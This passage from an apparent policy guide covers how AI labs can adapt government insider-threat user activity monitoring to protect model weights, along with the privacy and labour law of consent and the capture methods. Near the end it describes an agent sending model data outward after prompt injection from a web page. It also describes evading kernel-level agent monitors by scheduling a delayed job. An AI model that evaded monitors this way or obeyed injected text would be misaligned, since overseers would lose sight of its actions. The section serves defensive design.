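Many labs rent computing from cloud companies, so they do not fully control the machines that hold their weights. Agencies have a similar problem when they use each other's classified networks. The NITTF distinguishes three roles:

- **Owner:** an agency that owns and operates the network, and installs UAM on it.
- **Provider:** an agency that administers a network for others. It installs UAM and agrees in writing how to share the results.
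- **Subscriber:** an agency that uses a network it does not administer. It depends on the provider for monitoring and receives the results under the agreement.

Ownership here means controlling the enclave and having enough administrative rights to install the monitoring software. Agencies often wrongly assume that whichever agency supplies the connection is responsible, but that agency may only carry traffic between two enclaves without being able to see inside either.

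The NITTF wrote these definitions for agencies, but the same test works reasonably well for a lab and a cloud company, and the result depends on what the lab rents.

| What the lab rents | Who can install monitoring | Who sees the results | The lab's nearest role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space in a building for its own servers | The lab | The lab | Owner |
| Servers on which it has administrator rights | The lab, on the software it controls; the cloud company, on the equipment and software underneath | Each sees its own part | Owner of the upper layer, subscriber for the lower one |
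| A storage or training service that the cloud company runs | Mainly the cloud company | The cloud company, which may pass records to the lab | Subscriber |

The largest gap in the lab's monitoring is the cloud company's staff. An administrator there might be able to reach the equipment that runs the lab's servers, but the lab cannot install recording software on that person's computer. Only the cloud company can monitor its employees, so the lab has to require that monitoring in the contract.

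The government's minimum standards require an agreement between a provider and a subscriber to describe how the provider will identify suspicious behaviour and report it to the subscriber's insider threat staff. According to the NITTF, thorough agreements also explain how the subscriber can adjust the triggers or request focused observation, which is closer recording of one person. A lab's agreement with its cloud company should also state which of the company's employees can reach the lab's systems, how quickly the company must report a concern, how long it will keep the records, and who investigates if the suspect works for the company.

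The NITTF advises subscribers to get as much direct access to the results as possible, because they know their users and their work better than the provider does. If someone copies two terabytes between storage locations at three in the morning, the cloud company may see only a large transfer, but the lab would know whether a training run had just finished. Some subscribers also send the provider information about employees who worry them. A lab should be more cautious about this, because it would be giving personal information to another company, possibly one that develops competing models.

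A small lab may have to accept the cloud provider's standard terms. Confidential computing, in which hardware protects data from the rest of the machine during processing, could reduce how much the lab has to trust the provider's staff. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported it as a next step in 2024. But in March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues found gaps in commercial AI chips, whose makers did not design these protections to withstand physical attacks.

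### A lab of 3,000 people

A lab with 3,000 employees would collect 24,000 hours of activity every working day if it recorded everyone for eight hours. If 150 of those employees can access the weights, recording only them would reduce this to 1,200 hours.

The security team first checks permissions and finds another 60 people, all administrators, who could give themselves access, which raises the total from 150 to 210. The team then asks why each of the original 150 needs the weights. Suppose 120 of them only run experiments and can use a restricted interface, while 30 have to move, convert or repair the files. The lab builds an enclave for those files and removes everyone else's direct access. It also identifies 400 engineers who can read its most valuable code and research documents.

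| Group | People | What the lab records |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who handle the weight files | 30 | Everything they do in the enclave and on their company laptops |
| Administrators who could give themselves access | 60 | Everything they do in administrator sessions and on their company laptops |
| Researchers who use the restricted interface | 120 | Every session on the interface, with ordinary logs elsewhere |
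| Engineers who can read the most valuable code and documents | 400 | Ordinary logs, with alerts for bulk downloads and copying to outside services |
| Everyone else | 2,390 | Ordinary logs |

Only 90 people, or 3 per cent of the staff, have full UAM on their laptops. This plan protects the weights much better than the research secrets. One of the 400 engineers could retype a few lines describing a new training method into a personal email, and the alerts for bulk downloads would miss it. If the lab considered that risk serious enough, it could extend full UAM to this group, bringing the total to 490 people, or about 16 per cent. It could instead move the most valuable methods into separate repositories and record only the engineers who still needed access.

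## Giving notice and obtaining consent to monitoring

A lab has to tell people that it will record their activity before it starts. Agencies do this with a signed user agreement and a login banner, and a lab can copy most of the wording, but the legal effect is different. An agency needs the two documents mainly because the US Constitution limits government searches. That limit does not normally apply to a private lab, but wiretap, privacy and labour laws do, and in California some of them restrict a lab more than they restrict a federal agency.

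### What the user agreement and the banner contain

Everyone with a clearance first signs a user agreement acknowledging that they are monitored and that the results may be used against them. The agreement covers portable devices as well as the agency's networks. Under the NITTF's guidance, the senior official and the agency's lawyers must approve the wording, and the programme must be able to verify that everyone has signed. An electronic signature is enough.

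The consent banner appears at login and must state that the government owns the network, that users have no expectation of privacy there, that they consent to monitoring, and that improper use can lead to administrative, civil or criminal action.

The Department of Defense (2008) prescribed standard wording for the banner and the user agreement on all its systems. The banner blocks the computer until the user clicks "OK". It lists the purposes of monitoring, which range from network defence to investigations of misconduct, crime and espionage. It also reminds the user of the longer agreement, whose terms apply whether or not a banner appears. For BlackBerrys and other devices with little screen space, the department cut the banner to one line confirming that the user had read and accepted the agreement.

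A lab should follow the same division. The agreement can explain the monitoring in detail and give the employee time to ask questions, while the banner provides evidence at every login that the employee knew about the monitoring. Employees also need to renew the agreement. According to *United States v. Caputo* (2019), a federal criminal case, Oregon National Guard employees had to sign the computer policy before they got access and recertify every year. The system automatically redirected anyone overdue to a recertification page.

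The Defense Department's wording makes an exception for confidential communications with lawyers, psychotherapists and clergy about personal matters. The department may capture these communications along with everything else and may examine them to defend the network. But the user does not consent to their use to investigate misconduct, crime or espionage.

### Why a government employer needs consent

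The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government, including when it acts as an employer. In the Supreme Court case *O'Connor v. Ortega* (1987), officials at a California state hospital had searched the office of a psychiatrist, Magno Ortega, while investigating his conduct, and had taken personal items from his desk and filing cabinets. The justices agreed that he could reasonably expect privacy at least in the desk and cabinets. A majority also decided that a government employer does not need a warrant for a work-related search, but the search must be reasonable.

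Four of the justices added that an employee's expectation of privacy depends on the "operational realities of the workplace", including the employer's practices and rules. Banners therefore matter, because someone who clicks through a warning every morning will struggle to convince a court that they expected privacy.

Several federal appeals courts have accepted that reasoning. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Use of the EINSTEIN 2.0 Intrusion-Detection System* (2009), an opinion from the Justice Department lawyers who advise the executive branch, reviews the courts' decisions. Employees of a CIA division and a state university lost their privacy claims because written policies had warned them about monitoring. But a city employee had a reasonable expectation of privacy in his work computer, partly because the city had no such policy.

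A manager can undermine a good monitoring policy by contradicting it. In the Supreme Court case *Ontario v. Quon* (2010), police sergeant Jeff Quon had signed a policy that let his city monitor its network, and his department told officers that the policy also covered their pagers. A lieutenant then said he did not intend to audit Quon's messages and suggested that Quon could instead pay for exceeding the monthly limit. The department later obtained two months of transcripts. In one of those months, at most 57 of the 456 messages Quon sent or received during working hours concerned work.

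An appeals court found that Quon had a reasonable expectation of privacy, and the Office of Legal Counsel warned agencies not to repeat the lieutenant's mistake. The Supreme Court later ruled against Quon because the search was reasonable even if he did have that expectation. It deliberately left open how far an employer's policy can remove an expectation of privacy, but said that clearly communicated policies help shape it.

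Consent has another limit in government. The Office of Legal Counsel accepted that an agency cannot make employees choose between their jobs and an unreasonable search. It considered EINSTEIN 2.0 reasonable because the system scanned internet traffic for known malicious code and kept only the matching parts. The opinion did not cover national security systems or decide whether the same banner would justify other kinds of monitoring. UAM records far more than EINSTEIN did, so an agency needs a stronger reason for it, and protecting classified information is probably strong enough.

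### What changes for a private employer

Agencies use consent to overcome their employees' Fourth Amendment rights. A lab does not need consent for that purpose, because the Fourth Amendment does not limit a private company that monitors its own staff for its own reasons. Notice still helps a private employer when an employee claims a right to privacy under other laws. The Office of Legal Counsel cites a case in which an appeals court found that a company's announced policy of inspecting its computers had destroyed any reasonable expectation of privacy.

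Federal communications law does apply to a lab. The Wiretap Act, part of the U.S. Code's *18 U.S.C. § 2511* (2023), makes it a crime to intercept other people's calls, emails and other electronic messages. The Congressional Research Service's *Privacy* lists penalties of up to five years in prison and fines of up to $500,000 for an organisation, as well as civil damages. An employer can rely on two exceptions:

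- **Consent:** a private person may intercept a message if one party to it has agreed beforehand, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong.
- **Provider:** a company that provides a communication service may intercept messages in the normal course of its work, when this is necessary to run the service or protect the company's rights or property.

Consent is the safer basis for UAM. A lab that runs its own email server could argue that it is a provider protecting its property, but the argument is weaker for a chat service that another company runs. The lab would also struggle to argue that running an email system requires recording everything an employee does.

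An employee's consent covers only the monitoring they agreed to. In *Watkins v. L.M. Berry* (1983), a saleswoman knew that her employer monitored sales calls, but the appeals court held that this was not consent to listening in on her personal calls. In *Deal v. Spears* (1992), shop owners told an employee that they might monitor the phone to reduce personal calls, then secretly recorded her. The court refused to infer consent from this warning. A lab should therefore state plainly that it does record, and list what it records.

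Courts disagree about whether keystroke recording counts as interception, because the software may capture the typing before the computer transmits anything. A lab with clear written consent has less need to show that its recording is not interception.

The Stored Communications Act covers stored messages, such as email on a server. It exempts access that the service provider has authorised. In *Fraser v. Nationwide* (2003), an appeals court applied this exemption to an employer that had searched an employee's email on its own system.

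The exemption does not let an employer enter a personal account. In *Pure Power Boot Camp v. Warrior Fitness* (2008), a company used a login saved on its computer to read a former employee's Hotmail messages. The court held that this violated the act, even though company policy denied employees any right of privacy on its system. UAM makes this mistake easier to make because keystroke records can include passwords. A lab should forbid its analysts from using any personal password they find, however strong their suspicions.

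Some states also require notice. New York's Civil Rights Law applies to private employers that have a place of business in the state and monitor employees' calls, email or internet use. They must give new employees written notice, get their acknowledgement on paper or electronically, and post the notice where employees can easily see it. The notice must warn that monitoring may happen at any time and by any lawful means. The state's attorney general can seek up to $500 for a first violation, $1,000 for a second and $3,000 for each later one. Connecticut and Delaware have similar laws.

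A lab could easily meet these duties by giving employees in every state the same agreement, with the New York wording included.

### California's stricter rules

California's rules matter most for the leading labs. They come from the state constitution, a wiretap law and a data protection act, and an employee's signed consent satisfies only some of them.

**The constitutional right to privacy.** California voters added privacy to the state constitution in 1972. In *Hill v. NCAA* (1994), the state's supreme court held that this right applies against private organisations as well as the government. Student athletes at Stanford had challenged a drug-testing programme run by the NCAA, a private body that governs college sport. The court set out what a person must show:

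1. They have a legally protected privacy interest.
2. They had a reasonable expectation of privacy in the circumstances.
3. The invasion of their privacy was serious.

An organisation can still win by showing that the invasion serves a legitimate and important interest, though the other side can reply that a less intrusive method would have worked. The NCAA won partly because the athletes had advance notice and a chance to refuse. A lab's employee could therefore bring a constitutional claim against the lab, which an engineer in most other states could not do against a private employer. Notice and consent would make the claim much weaker.

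*Hernandez v. Hillsides* (2009) shows how the test works in an office. Hillsides ran a home for abused children and discovered that someone was using an office computer at night to view pornography. The director hid a camera in the office without telling the two women who used it during the day. He switched on the recording only after they had gone home, so the camera never recorded either of them. The California Supreme Court found that he had intruded on their reasonable expectation of privacy, but ruled for Hillsides because the intrusion was not serious enough. The employer had a good reason for the camera, aimed it at one place and limited who could use it.

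A lab using UAM tells employees that it records them, which Hillsides did not do with its camera, and this helps the lab's case. But the lab records them all day, for months, without suspecting any of them, which hurts its case. A court would probably accept this monitoring more readily on a dedicated machine that handles model weights than on a laptop that the employee also uses for ordinary work.

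A signed monitoring agreement can cover a company computer used at home. In *TBG Insurance Services v. Superior Court* (2002), a company gave an employee a second computer for home use, and he signed a policy allowing the company to monitor both machines. A California appeals court held that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the home computer, even though his family also used it.

The California Invasion of Privacy Act is stricter than the federal Wiretap Act. Section 631 of the state's Penal Code generally bars outsiders from reading a message in transit without the consent of all parties, and Section 632 bars anyone from recording a confidential conversation without that consent. A person can sue an employer that violates their rights for $5,000 per violation or three times their actual losses, whichever is greater.

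An employee can consent only for themselves. Suppose a lab's software records a video call between an engineer and a supplier. The engineer has signed the agreement, but the supplier may not know about the recording. The law of the supplier's state may apply even if the lab is in another state. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), the California Supreme Court applied California law to a firm whose staff in Georgia had recorded calls with clients in California.

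Federal agencies avoid this problem. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Reaffirming Use of the EINSTEIN 2.0 Intrusion-Detection System* (2009) concluded that federal law overrides any extra requirements that state wiretap laws, including section 631, would impose on agencies running that system. A private lab lacks this protection, even if it copies an agency's banner word for word.

It is less clear how section 631 applies to software on an employee's own machine. A screenshot taken after an email arrives may not count as reading it in transit, and the lab could argue that it is a party to its employees' work messages. Some federal judges in California have treated a software supplier as an outsider if the supplier could use the captured messages for its own purposes. A lab can reduce that risk by running the monitoring software on its own servers, or by forbidding the supplier to use the data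 and making sure it cannot.

**Rights over the records.** The California Consumer Privacy Act has fully covered employees' data since January 2023, and any large lab will meet its revenue threshold. The lab must tell employees which kinds of personal information it collects, why it collects them, and how long it keeps each kind or how it sets that period. It may collect and keep only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to those purposes. Employees can ask to see, correct or delete their information. The act treats account passwords and the contents of messages not meant for the employer as sensitive.

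A lab can refuse to delete records that it reasonably needs for security. The act has no equally clear security exception to an employee's right to see those records, although it does protect trade secrets, which might include the lab's detection rules. An employee who is stealing secrets could therefore ask for their own records to find out what the lab has noticed. The lab should decide in advance, with its lawyers, how to answer such a request.

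The agreement cannot waive these rights, because the act voids any contract term that does. Regulations that took effect in January 2026 also require a company to complete a risk assessment before it starts processing sensitive information, except for routine personnel tasks such as payroll. UAM would almost certainly need one. Further rules apply from January 2027 to companies that let software make important decisions about employees, such as dismissal, without meaningful human involvement.

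California's legislature passed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", in 2025, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October. It would have required employers to tell workers about automated systems used in employment decisions, and barred them from disciplining or dismissing someone based solely on such a system. Another bill, AB 1331, would have restricted surveillance in places such as changing rooms and break rooms. It passed the Assembly in 2025 but not the Senate, so the Senate could still take it up in 2026.

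California's two-year legislative session ended in November 2026, and most new state laws take effect the following January. A lab writing its notice now should check which of the session's workplace bills became law. None of the bills would have banned recording work on a secure system, so they are more likely to change what the lab must disclose than whether it can monitor.

Regulators in the European Union and the United Kingdom rarely accept an employee's consent as freely given, so a lab there needs another legal basis for monitoring and must show that the monitoring is necessary and proportionate.

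### Employees who organise

The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees, but not supervisors, when they act together over pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union. An employer may not spy on this activity or give employees the impression of doing so, even if they have signed a monitoring agreement.

Ordinary security monitoring is generally lawful even if it happens to record engineers complaining about their pay. The lab would face legal trouble if it introduced the monitoring because employees had started to organise, or set it to flag words such as "union" and "petition". If employees already have a union, the lab may also have to bargain with it before installing new surveillance.

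In 2022 the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that enforces the act, proposed treating some intrusive monitoring as presumptively unlawful. A successor withdrew the proposal in February 2025, but the older ban on spying remains. The wording of an agreement also matters, because a rule against discussing "anything about the company" could discourage employees from discussing their wages.

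### When a lab acts for the government

The Fourth Amendment can apply to a private company that carries out a search as the government's agent. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), private railways tested workers for drugs and alcohol under federal regulations that required some tests and authorised others. The Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment applied even to the optional tests, because the government had removed legal barriers to them, strongly encouraged them and wanted access to the results. The Court upheld the testing programme as reasonable.

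Courts in California and other western states mainly ask whether the government knew of and accepted the search, and whether the company meant to help law enforcement or serve its own purposes. A lab that designs its own programme to protect its models, finds evidence of theft and reports it to the FBI would normally remain a private party. If an FBI agent asked the lab to start recording a particular engineer's keystrokes, the lab might be acting for the government.

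In *United States v. Ziegler* (2007), staff at a private company copied an employee's hard drive during an FBI investigation, and the appeals court treated them as government agents. The court found that the employee had a reasonable expectation of privacy in his locked office, but it allowed the search because the company owned the computer, routinely monitored its use and could consent to a search. A lab's monitoring policy could therefore support a government search as well as the lab's own monitoring.

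The question of whether a lab is acting as a government agent could come up more often if labs join the security partnerships that the White House proposed in 2026. Sharing general threat warnings should not make a lab a government agent. If the government told the lab whom to monitor, or required it to hand over the recordings, the partnership would be much closer to *Skinner*. The lab should record in writing its own reasons for each decision to monitor someone, and ask for a warrant or other formal order when investigators want it to do more.

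### A banner for a weight enclave

In the earlier example of a lab with 3,000 employees, 30 people handled the weight files inside an enclave. Suppose that the enclave has no connection to outside networks. Each of the 30 signs a detailed agreement, and this banner appears whenever they log in:

| Wording | Reason for it |
|---|---|
| "This system belongs to the lab. Use it only for authorised work." | It establishes ownership and rules out personal use, as government banners do. |
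| "The lab records your keystrokes, screen, commands and file activity whenever you use this system." | Employees can consent only to what they know about. "Records" is safer than "may record". |
| "The lab uses these records to protect its models, investigate suspected misconduct and meet its legal duties." | California requires the lab to disclose its purposes and keep its use of the data in proportion to them. |
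| "The lab may use the records in disciplinary or legal proceedings, and may give them to the authorities." | This matches the government's warning that the results can count against the user. |
| "Do not use this system for personal messages, including messages to a lawyer, doctor or therapist." | It keeps private and legally protected conversations out of the recordings. |
| "Nothing here limits your right to discuss pay and working conditions or to report wrongdoing." | It avoids discouraging activity that labour and whistleblower laws protect. |
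| "Select 'I agree' to consent to this recording and continue." | It creates a dated record of consent and blocks access until the person responds. |

The wording on purposes is deliberately narrower than in the model government banner that the Office of Legal Counsel reviewed, which allows monitoring for "any lawful government purpose". A lab that wrote "any lawful business purpose" would gain flexibility but find it harder to show a California court or regulator that its monitoring was proportionate. If a lab later wanted to use the recordings to judge how productive people were, it should have to tell them first.

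The banner also leaves out the government's statement that users have no reasonable expectation of privacy. Including it would probably help a lab in court. But the specific description of the recording already provides most of that benefit, and the broad statement would be misleading if employees still had rights over their data. The lab could instead put a narrower statement in the agreement, covering only activity on the enclave.

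An employee who refuses to sign should lose access to the enclave but, if possible, keep their job and move to other work. The lab can lawfully make consent a condition of working with the weights. Offering other work makes the consent look more voluntary, which matters under California's constitution, and is a small burden when only 30 people need this access.

The agreement needs to back up the ban on personal messages, because courts disagree about what happens when someone ignores such a rule. In *Holmes v. Petrovich* (2011), a California appeals court held that an employee lost lawyer-client confidentiality by emailing her lawyer from her work account after her employer had warned that it could monitor email. In *Stengart v. Loving Care* (2010), New Jersey's supreme court protected messages an employee sent to her lawyer through a personal webmail account on a company laptop. The lab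 should promise, as the Defense Department does, not to use employees' messages to their lawyers in investigations. A lawyer who is not on the case should separate these messages before analysts read the file.

Outsiders' consent is mostly not a problem inside the enclave, because nobody can email or call from there. It is a problem on the company laptops of the same 30 people and the 60 administrators whom the lab also records in full. A footer on the lab's emails could warn outsiders about monitoring, but someone writing to the lab for the first time would not have seen it. For calls, the lab can play an announcement before any recording starts. For email, it can search delivered messages on its own server instead of intercepting them in transit, although it may then detect problems later.

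Personal accounts are the hardest case. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded that an agency may scan messages in an employee's personal webmail when the employee opens it on a government computer, because people who write to the employee take the risk that the employee has agreed to monitoring. In City of Ontario v. Quon, the Supreme Court did not decide whether the people who had texted the employee had rights of their own, and it described searching a personal email account as far more intrusive than reading messages on an employer's pager. The legal risk is greater for a lab in California, where all parties must consent to monitoring. California labour law also generally forbids an employer to demand an employee's personal email or social media passwords, but lets it request relevant content from personal accounts during a misconduct investigation.

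The simplest answer is to block personal email and chat services on all 90 laptops and let people use their own phones on a separate guest network that the lab doesn't inspect. The block would also remove an easy way to leak research secrets. The lab would no longer see suspicious messages that an engineer might have sent from a personal account at work, but someone planning a theft could already have sent them from a phone.

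## Capturing keystrokes, screens, application content and files

Most UAM products put a small program, called a sensor, on each endpoint. The sensor takes its settings from a central server and sends back what it collects. It has to run on the endpoint because nothing elsewhere on the network can collect every detail of what a person does on that machine, as the NITTF's *Guide to Accompany the National Insider Threat Policy and Minimum Standards* (2013) explains.

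These methods suit someone who works at a keyboard and screen. AI researchers do much of their work on remote Linux servers that have neither, so a lab needs to know which methods still work there.

### Keystrokes

When someone presses a key, the operating system passes the keystroke to the active program. The sensor gets a copy and saves it with the time and the name of the window. An analyst can then read text that the person typed and deleted, or searched for on a network drive. An ordinary log would usually not contain this text.

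A keystroke record omits anything the person did not type. If they paste a paragraph, it shows the key combination but not the text, unless the sensor also copies the clipboard. In a terminal, a window for typing commands, people often type the start of a file name and press Tab to complete it, so the record may contain only the first few letters of the name.

Keystroke capture also collects the most sensitive private material. The NITTF warns that monitoring data may contain passwords and social security numbers. At a lab it could also contain access keys, which let software log in to other systems, and messages to a doctor or a spouse. CurrentWare's *User Activity Monitoring Software Built for Productivity, Security & Compliance* describes a product that omits keystroke recording for this reason. A lab can reduce the problem by having staff log in with hardware keys, which leave no password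 to record.

Research work needs different versions of the method:

- **Remote terminals:** The sensor on a laptop can record what an engineer types to a server. It is usually better to record the session on the server, or at a gateway that everyone must connect through, because that captures the completed file names and the server's replies too. Linux's own audit system can also log terminal input, and by default it skips text typed at a hidden password prompt.
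- **Notebooks:** A notebook is a document, usually open in a browser, in which a researcher writes blocks of code and runs them on a server. Keystrokes show the edits but not reliably which version ran, and a terminal recorder shows nothing. The notebook server has to log each block it runs and who ran it.
- **Scripts:** One short command can start a script that moves thousands of files. The NITTF lists writing scripts to delete, change or move files among the patterns in known insider cases. Keystrokes could include the script if the person typed it, but not if they downloaded it. To find out what it did, the lab has to log the programs the server starts and the files they open.

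### Screens

Screen capture sensors save an image of the display at fixed intervals or when something changes, such as a new window opening. The images show what someone read, even if they copied nothing. Some agencies also use near-real-time video, which the NITTF calls invaluable for resolving odd events.

Still images can miss pages that are open only briefly. A sensor that saves one every 30 seconds has a one in three chance of catching a page that is open for ten seconds. The images also capture anything else on screen, such as a clinic's test results or a family chat. Passwords usually appear as dots, but an image of an open settings file can expose access keys, which are often stored there as plain text.

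Screen capture doesn't work on a server without a screen. The sensor on the user's laptop can take screenshots of the terminal window, but a text recording of the same session is smaller and much easier to search. Screen capture is more useful for design documents, charts and notebooks.

### Application content

Emails and chat messages normally cross the network encrypted, so a network log might show only that a laptop sent a few kilobytes to a chat service. A sensor on the laptop can collect the text before the application encrypts it or after the application decrypts it. The sensor may use a browser extension or a plug-in, or send web traffic through a program that decrypts and inspects it. DTEX's *Proactive Insider Risk Management for the Public Sector* (2024) includes this last technique.

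Suppliers use the term "application content" for very different things. Syteca (2025), for example, lists application names and window titles under the application content requirement. A window title might show that an engineer had a chat open with someone called Sam, but not the messages themselves. Before buying, a lab should ask to see a captured message from each application its staff use.

This method misses applications that the sensor does not support, and anything said aloud or sent from a personal phone. It also collects messages from the other people in each conversation, who may not have agreed to monitoring. ISACA's *Conducting User Activity Monitoring Using Existing IT Infrastructure* advises companies to take care not to collect health records, financial information or protected conversations with lawyers and clergy. Excluding the web addresses of banks, clinics and personal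 webmail would prevent much of this collection.

Research servers may have no email or chat to read. The equivalent content is the code people submit, the notebook cells they run and the requests they make to a model, and the lab can log all three on its own systems.

### File shadowing

A sensor can recognise a renamed document by its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the document's contents. Renaming or moving the file doesn't change the hash, but editing even one character of the contents does. DTEX therefore also tracks a file's lineage, the chain of copies and edits that connects it to the original. An ordinary log may record each copy and edit without connecting them.

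Lineage matters more for model weights than for most documents. Developers routinely split weights into many files, convert them to other formats, or store the numbers less precisely to make the model cheaper to run. Each step changes the hashes, but anyone who has the results still has the model. Hashing weights is also slow, because reading two terabytes at one gigabyte per second takes about 33 minutes. A lab could hash the weights once, when it saves them, and then rely on a record of which programs read those files and what they wrote afterwards.

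File shadowing collects less private material than the other methods, although a file name such as "divorce agreement" still reveals private information. A sensor on a laptop cannot track files copied from one server to another, so the lab also needs file shadowing on its servers and storage.

### Copying weights and photographing a document

Suppose one engineer uses a script to copy two terabytes of weights to an outside server at night. Another opens a document describing a new training method and photographs the screen with a phone.

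| Record | Copying the weights | Photographing the document |
|---|---|---|
| Keystrokes | The command that scheduled the script, perhaps hours earlier | Perhaps a search for the document |
| Screen capture | A line or two in a terminal window | The document, but not the phone |
| Application content | Usually nothing | The document's text, if the sensor supports the application |
| File shadowing | The link between the original and any copy made on a monitored system | No copy to follow |
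| Storage log | Two terabytes read by one account | An ordinary opening of a file |
| Network log | A transfer lasting at least 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second | Nothing beyond the document loading |

Storage and network logs, which are not UAM capture methods, give the clearest evidence of the copying. Neither log records the phone photograph. Screen capture could later help an investigator work out who had viewed the document, but only a physical rule, such as the SL5 draft's ban on cameras in its secure areas, would prevent the photograph.

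Model weights are far too large to steal by photographing a screen, so a lab mainly concerned with protecting them should prioritize storage and network logs over screen capture. Labs that worry about research secrets have more reason to use both the logs and screen capture.

### Tying records to one person

Each record needs an account name, a device, a session number and a time. The account must belong to one person, so ODNI includes controls that restrict shared accounts and end shared credentials. Tying activity to one person is harder on Linux, where administrators often switch to root, an account with full control of the system. The audit system can keep the identity of the person who first logged in, so a lab should make people log in as themselves before they switch. If jobs on a server cluster start under the scheduling software's account, the lab also has to record who submitted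 them.

An account name doesn't prove who was at the keyboard. The NITTF gives the example of someone who badges into one building at 08:10 and apparently logs in at a computer in another building at 08:12. Somebody else may be using the account or the badge. Labs would attribute activity more reliably if they compared logins with door records and required a hardware key for each sensitive session.

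### When an AI agent does the typing

A coding agent takes an instruction in plain English, then writes and runs commands until the task is done. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes agents that run on work laptops with all the privileges of the person using them. A keystroke record might contain one sentence, "clear some space on the test server", but none of the 200 commands the agent then runs, and screen capture might show only the agent's summary.

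The NITTF defines a user as an individual or a process "acting on behalf of an individual", which would cover an agent working under a researcher's account. Monitoring should therefore include the agent's actions. But the definition does not help an investigator distinguish them from the researcher's. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that if an agent uses a person's credentials, every later log attributes its actions to that person.

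If an agent sends part of a model to an outside server, the researcher using it may have ordered the theft, the agent may have misunderstood a harmless request, or it may have followed instructions that an attacker hid in a web page (prompt injection). A log with only the researcher's name fits all three, so it could incriminate an innocent person or give a thief an excuse.

Credentials can supply the separate agent identities that the security adviser Erik Avakian recommends. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes a credential that names both the person who granted authority and the agent using it. This already works reasonably well within one organisation, including a lab whose agents stay on its own systems, but is much harder when agents work across organisations. Some older services accept only a simple access key, so the agent should reach them through a gateway that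 logs both names before passing on the request.

*SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, would have every log entry identify who requested an action, which agents planned and executed it, which tool they used and under whose authority. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds identifiers that connect a task to the one that started it. For a lab, a useful record would contain:

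| What to log | What it helps an investigator establish |
|---|---|
| The person, the agent and the particular session | Who gave the instruction and which copy of the agent acted |
| The instruction, and any outside text the agent read | Whether the person asked for the action or an attacker may have caused it |
| The session that started this one, if any | How a task passed from one agent to another |
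| Each command or tool, with the files and connections it used | What the agent did, whatever its summary says |
| The permissions it used, and any human approval | Whether it had authority, and who agreed to the action |
| The time and the result | The order of events and whether the action succeeded |

The agent should not be able to edit this record. If it can change any file the researcher can, a log in the researcher's folder is weak evidence, so the lab should send each entry immediately to a system that neither the agent nor the researcher controls.

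The lab also needs a way to connect an instruction with effects that come much later. *AgentSight* (2025) introduced a tool that observes an agent from inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and follows the programs the agent starts. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed how an attacker could evade this tool by having an agent schedule a job to run an hour later. The tool doesn't follow that job because the system's scheduler starts it.

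Their alternative reads the agent's exchanges with the model before encryption, numbers each one, and attaches that number to the programs, files and connections that follow. When the scheduler later opened the file that the agent had written, the number passed to the new program, and the researchers could trace that program's outside connection to the original request. The tool slowed three tasks by between 4.5 and 8 per cent. That slowdown is tolerable on a sensitive server, but Bao and colleagues tested only two attacks and did not measure how often the tool makes false links or misses real ones.

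Unapproved agents are a separate problem. Canale and Soulis built a Windows detector and tested it on 12 artificial agents and on ordinary programs that behaved the same way but contacted a service unrelated to AI. Two rules based only on behaviour wrongly flagged all the ordinary programs. The detector, which also checks which service a program contacts, flagged none of them and found every agent in most runs. But it detected an agent that worked intermittently in only about one scan in three, and it missed agents inside WSL 2, a way of running Linux on Windows. The test used one computer, so these rates may not hold elsewhere. The results support letting only registered agents reach sensitive systems, rather than trying to spot unregistered ones by their behaviour.

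Agent records are also sensitive. *Tracing the Messy Middle* (2026) notes that coding agents' exchanges can contain private source code, credentials and unreleased features. A lab that sent these records to an outside logging service could leak the secrets it was trying to protect.

Standards for connecting an AI agent's actions to human authorisation are at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, asks how to make that connection but does not yet prescribe an answer. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the draft drew more than 600 formal responses. A lab should start logging now, in a format it can change later.

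### One comprehensive tool or several

Most agencies choose a single comprehensive tool, which helps analysts understand an event quickly, according to the NITTF. The tool labels keystrokes, screens and files with consistent user names and times, and the lab deals with only one supplier. But the sensor has deep access to every machine that runs it, so one flaw could expose everything.

A lab can instead combine tools it may already own, such as a central system for analysing security logs and data loss prevention software, which looks for sensitive files leaving the company. This combination suits research servers better, because the most useful evidence there comes from terminals, notebooks, storage and agents. Agencies make similar compromises. The NITTF reports that they add local auditing on some sensitive systems where they struggle to install UAM.

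Combining tools takes more work. The storage system may record an engineer under an account number and the chat service under an email address, and if their clocks differ by a minute, events can appear in the wrong order. *Tracing the Messy Middle* found that, by default, common tracing tools do not connect one developer's sessions in two coding agents. A lab would need synchronised clocks and a shared list of identities, and ODNI's controls have counterparts to both.

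For most labs the best arrangement is probably one commercial tool on laptops and a combination on servers.

### Constant or staged capture

A lab can record everything all the time, or collect metadata first and content only when it has a reason. Metadata describes an action without recording its content. For a message, it includes the time, size and recipient. DTEX's product collects metadata continuously and turns on keystroke, screen and content capture for a person under focused observation. The metadata comes to about 5 megabytes per user per day, according to DTEX's *CNSSD 504 Requirements Mapping*. The product can also replace names with codes.

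A private lab can decide for itself whether to record only when needed, but it is unclear whether the government's rules would accept this everywhere. A system that can turn on recording when needed arguably has the capability that CNSSD 504 requires, but the NITTF describes UAM as "continuous" collection. A federal security control, *AU-14 Session Audit*, is more flexible because it lets an organisation choose whose sessions to record and in what circumstances.

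Constant capture records what happened before anyone was suspicious. If an engineer sends a secret on Monday and an alert follows on Wednesday, staged capture will have missed the message. But constant capture also creates a large store of innocent people's passwords and conversations, and is harder to justify under California's proportionality requirement.

A lab could compromise by keeping a few days of encrypted content on each laptop and opening it only after an approved request. That would let it recover Monday's message, but the lab would still be collecting private material and would have to disclose it.

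The choice can also depend on the machine. DTEX allows capture rules by device and application as well as by person. Constant capture makes sense in an enclave, where employees have agreed to do only authorised work and one theft could be irreversible. Staged capture is a better default on office laptops.

### Which methods to use where

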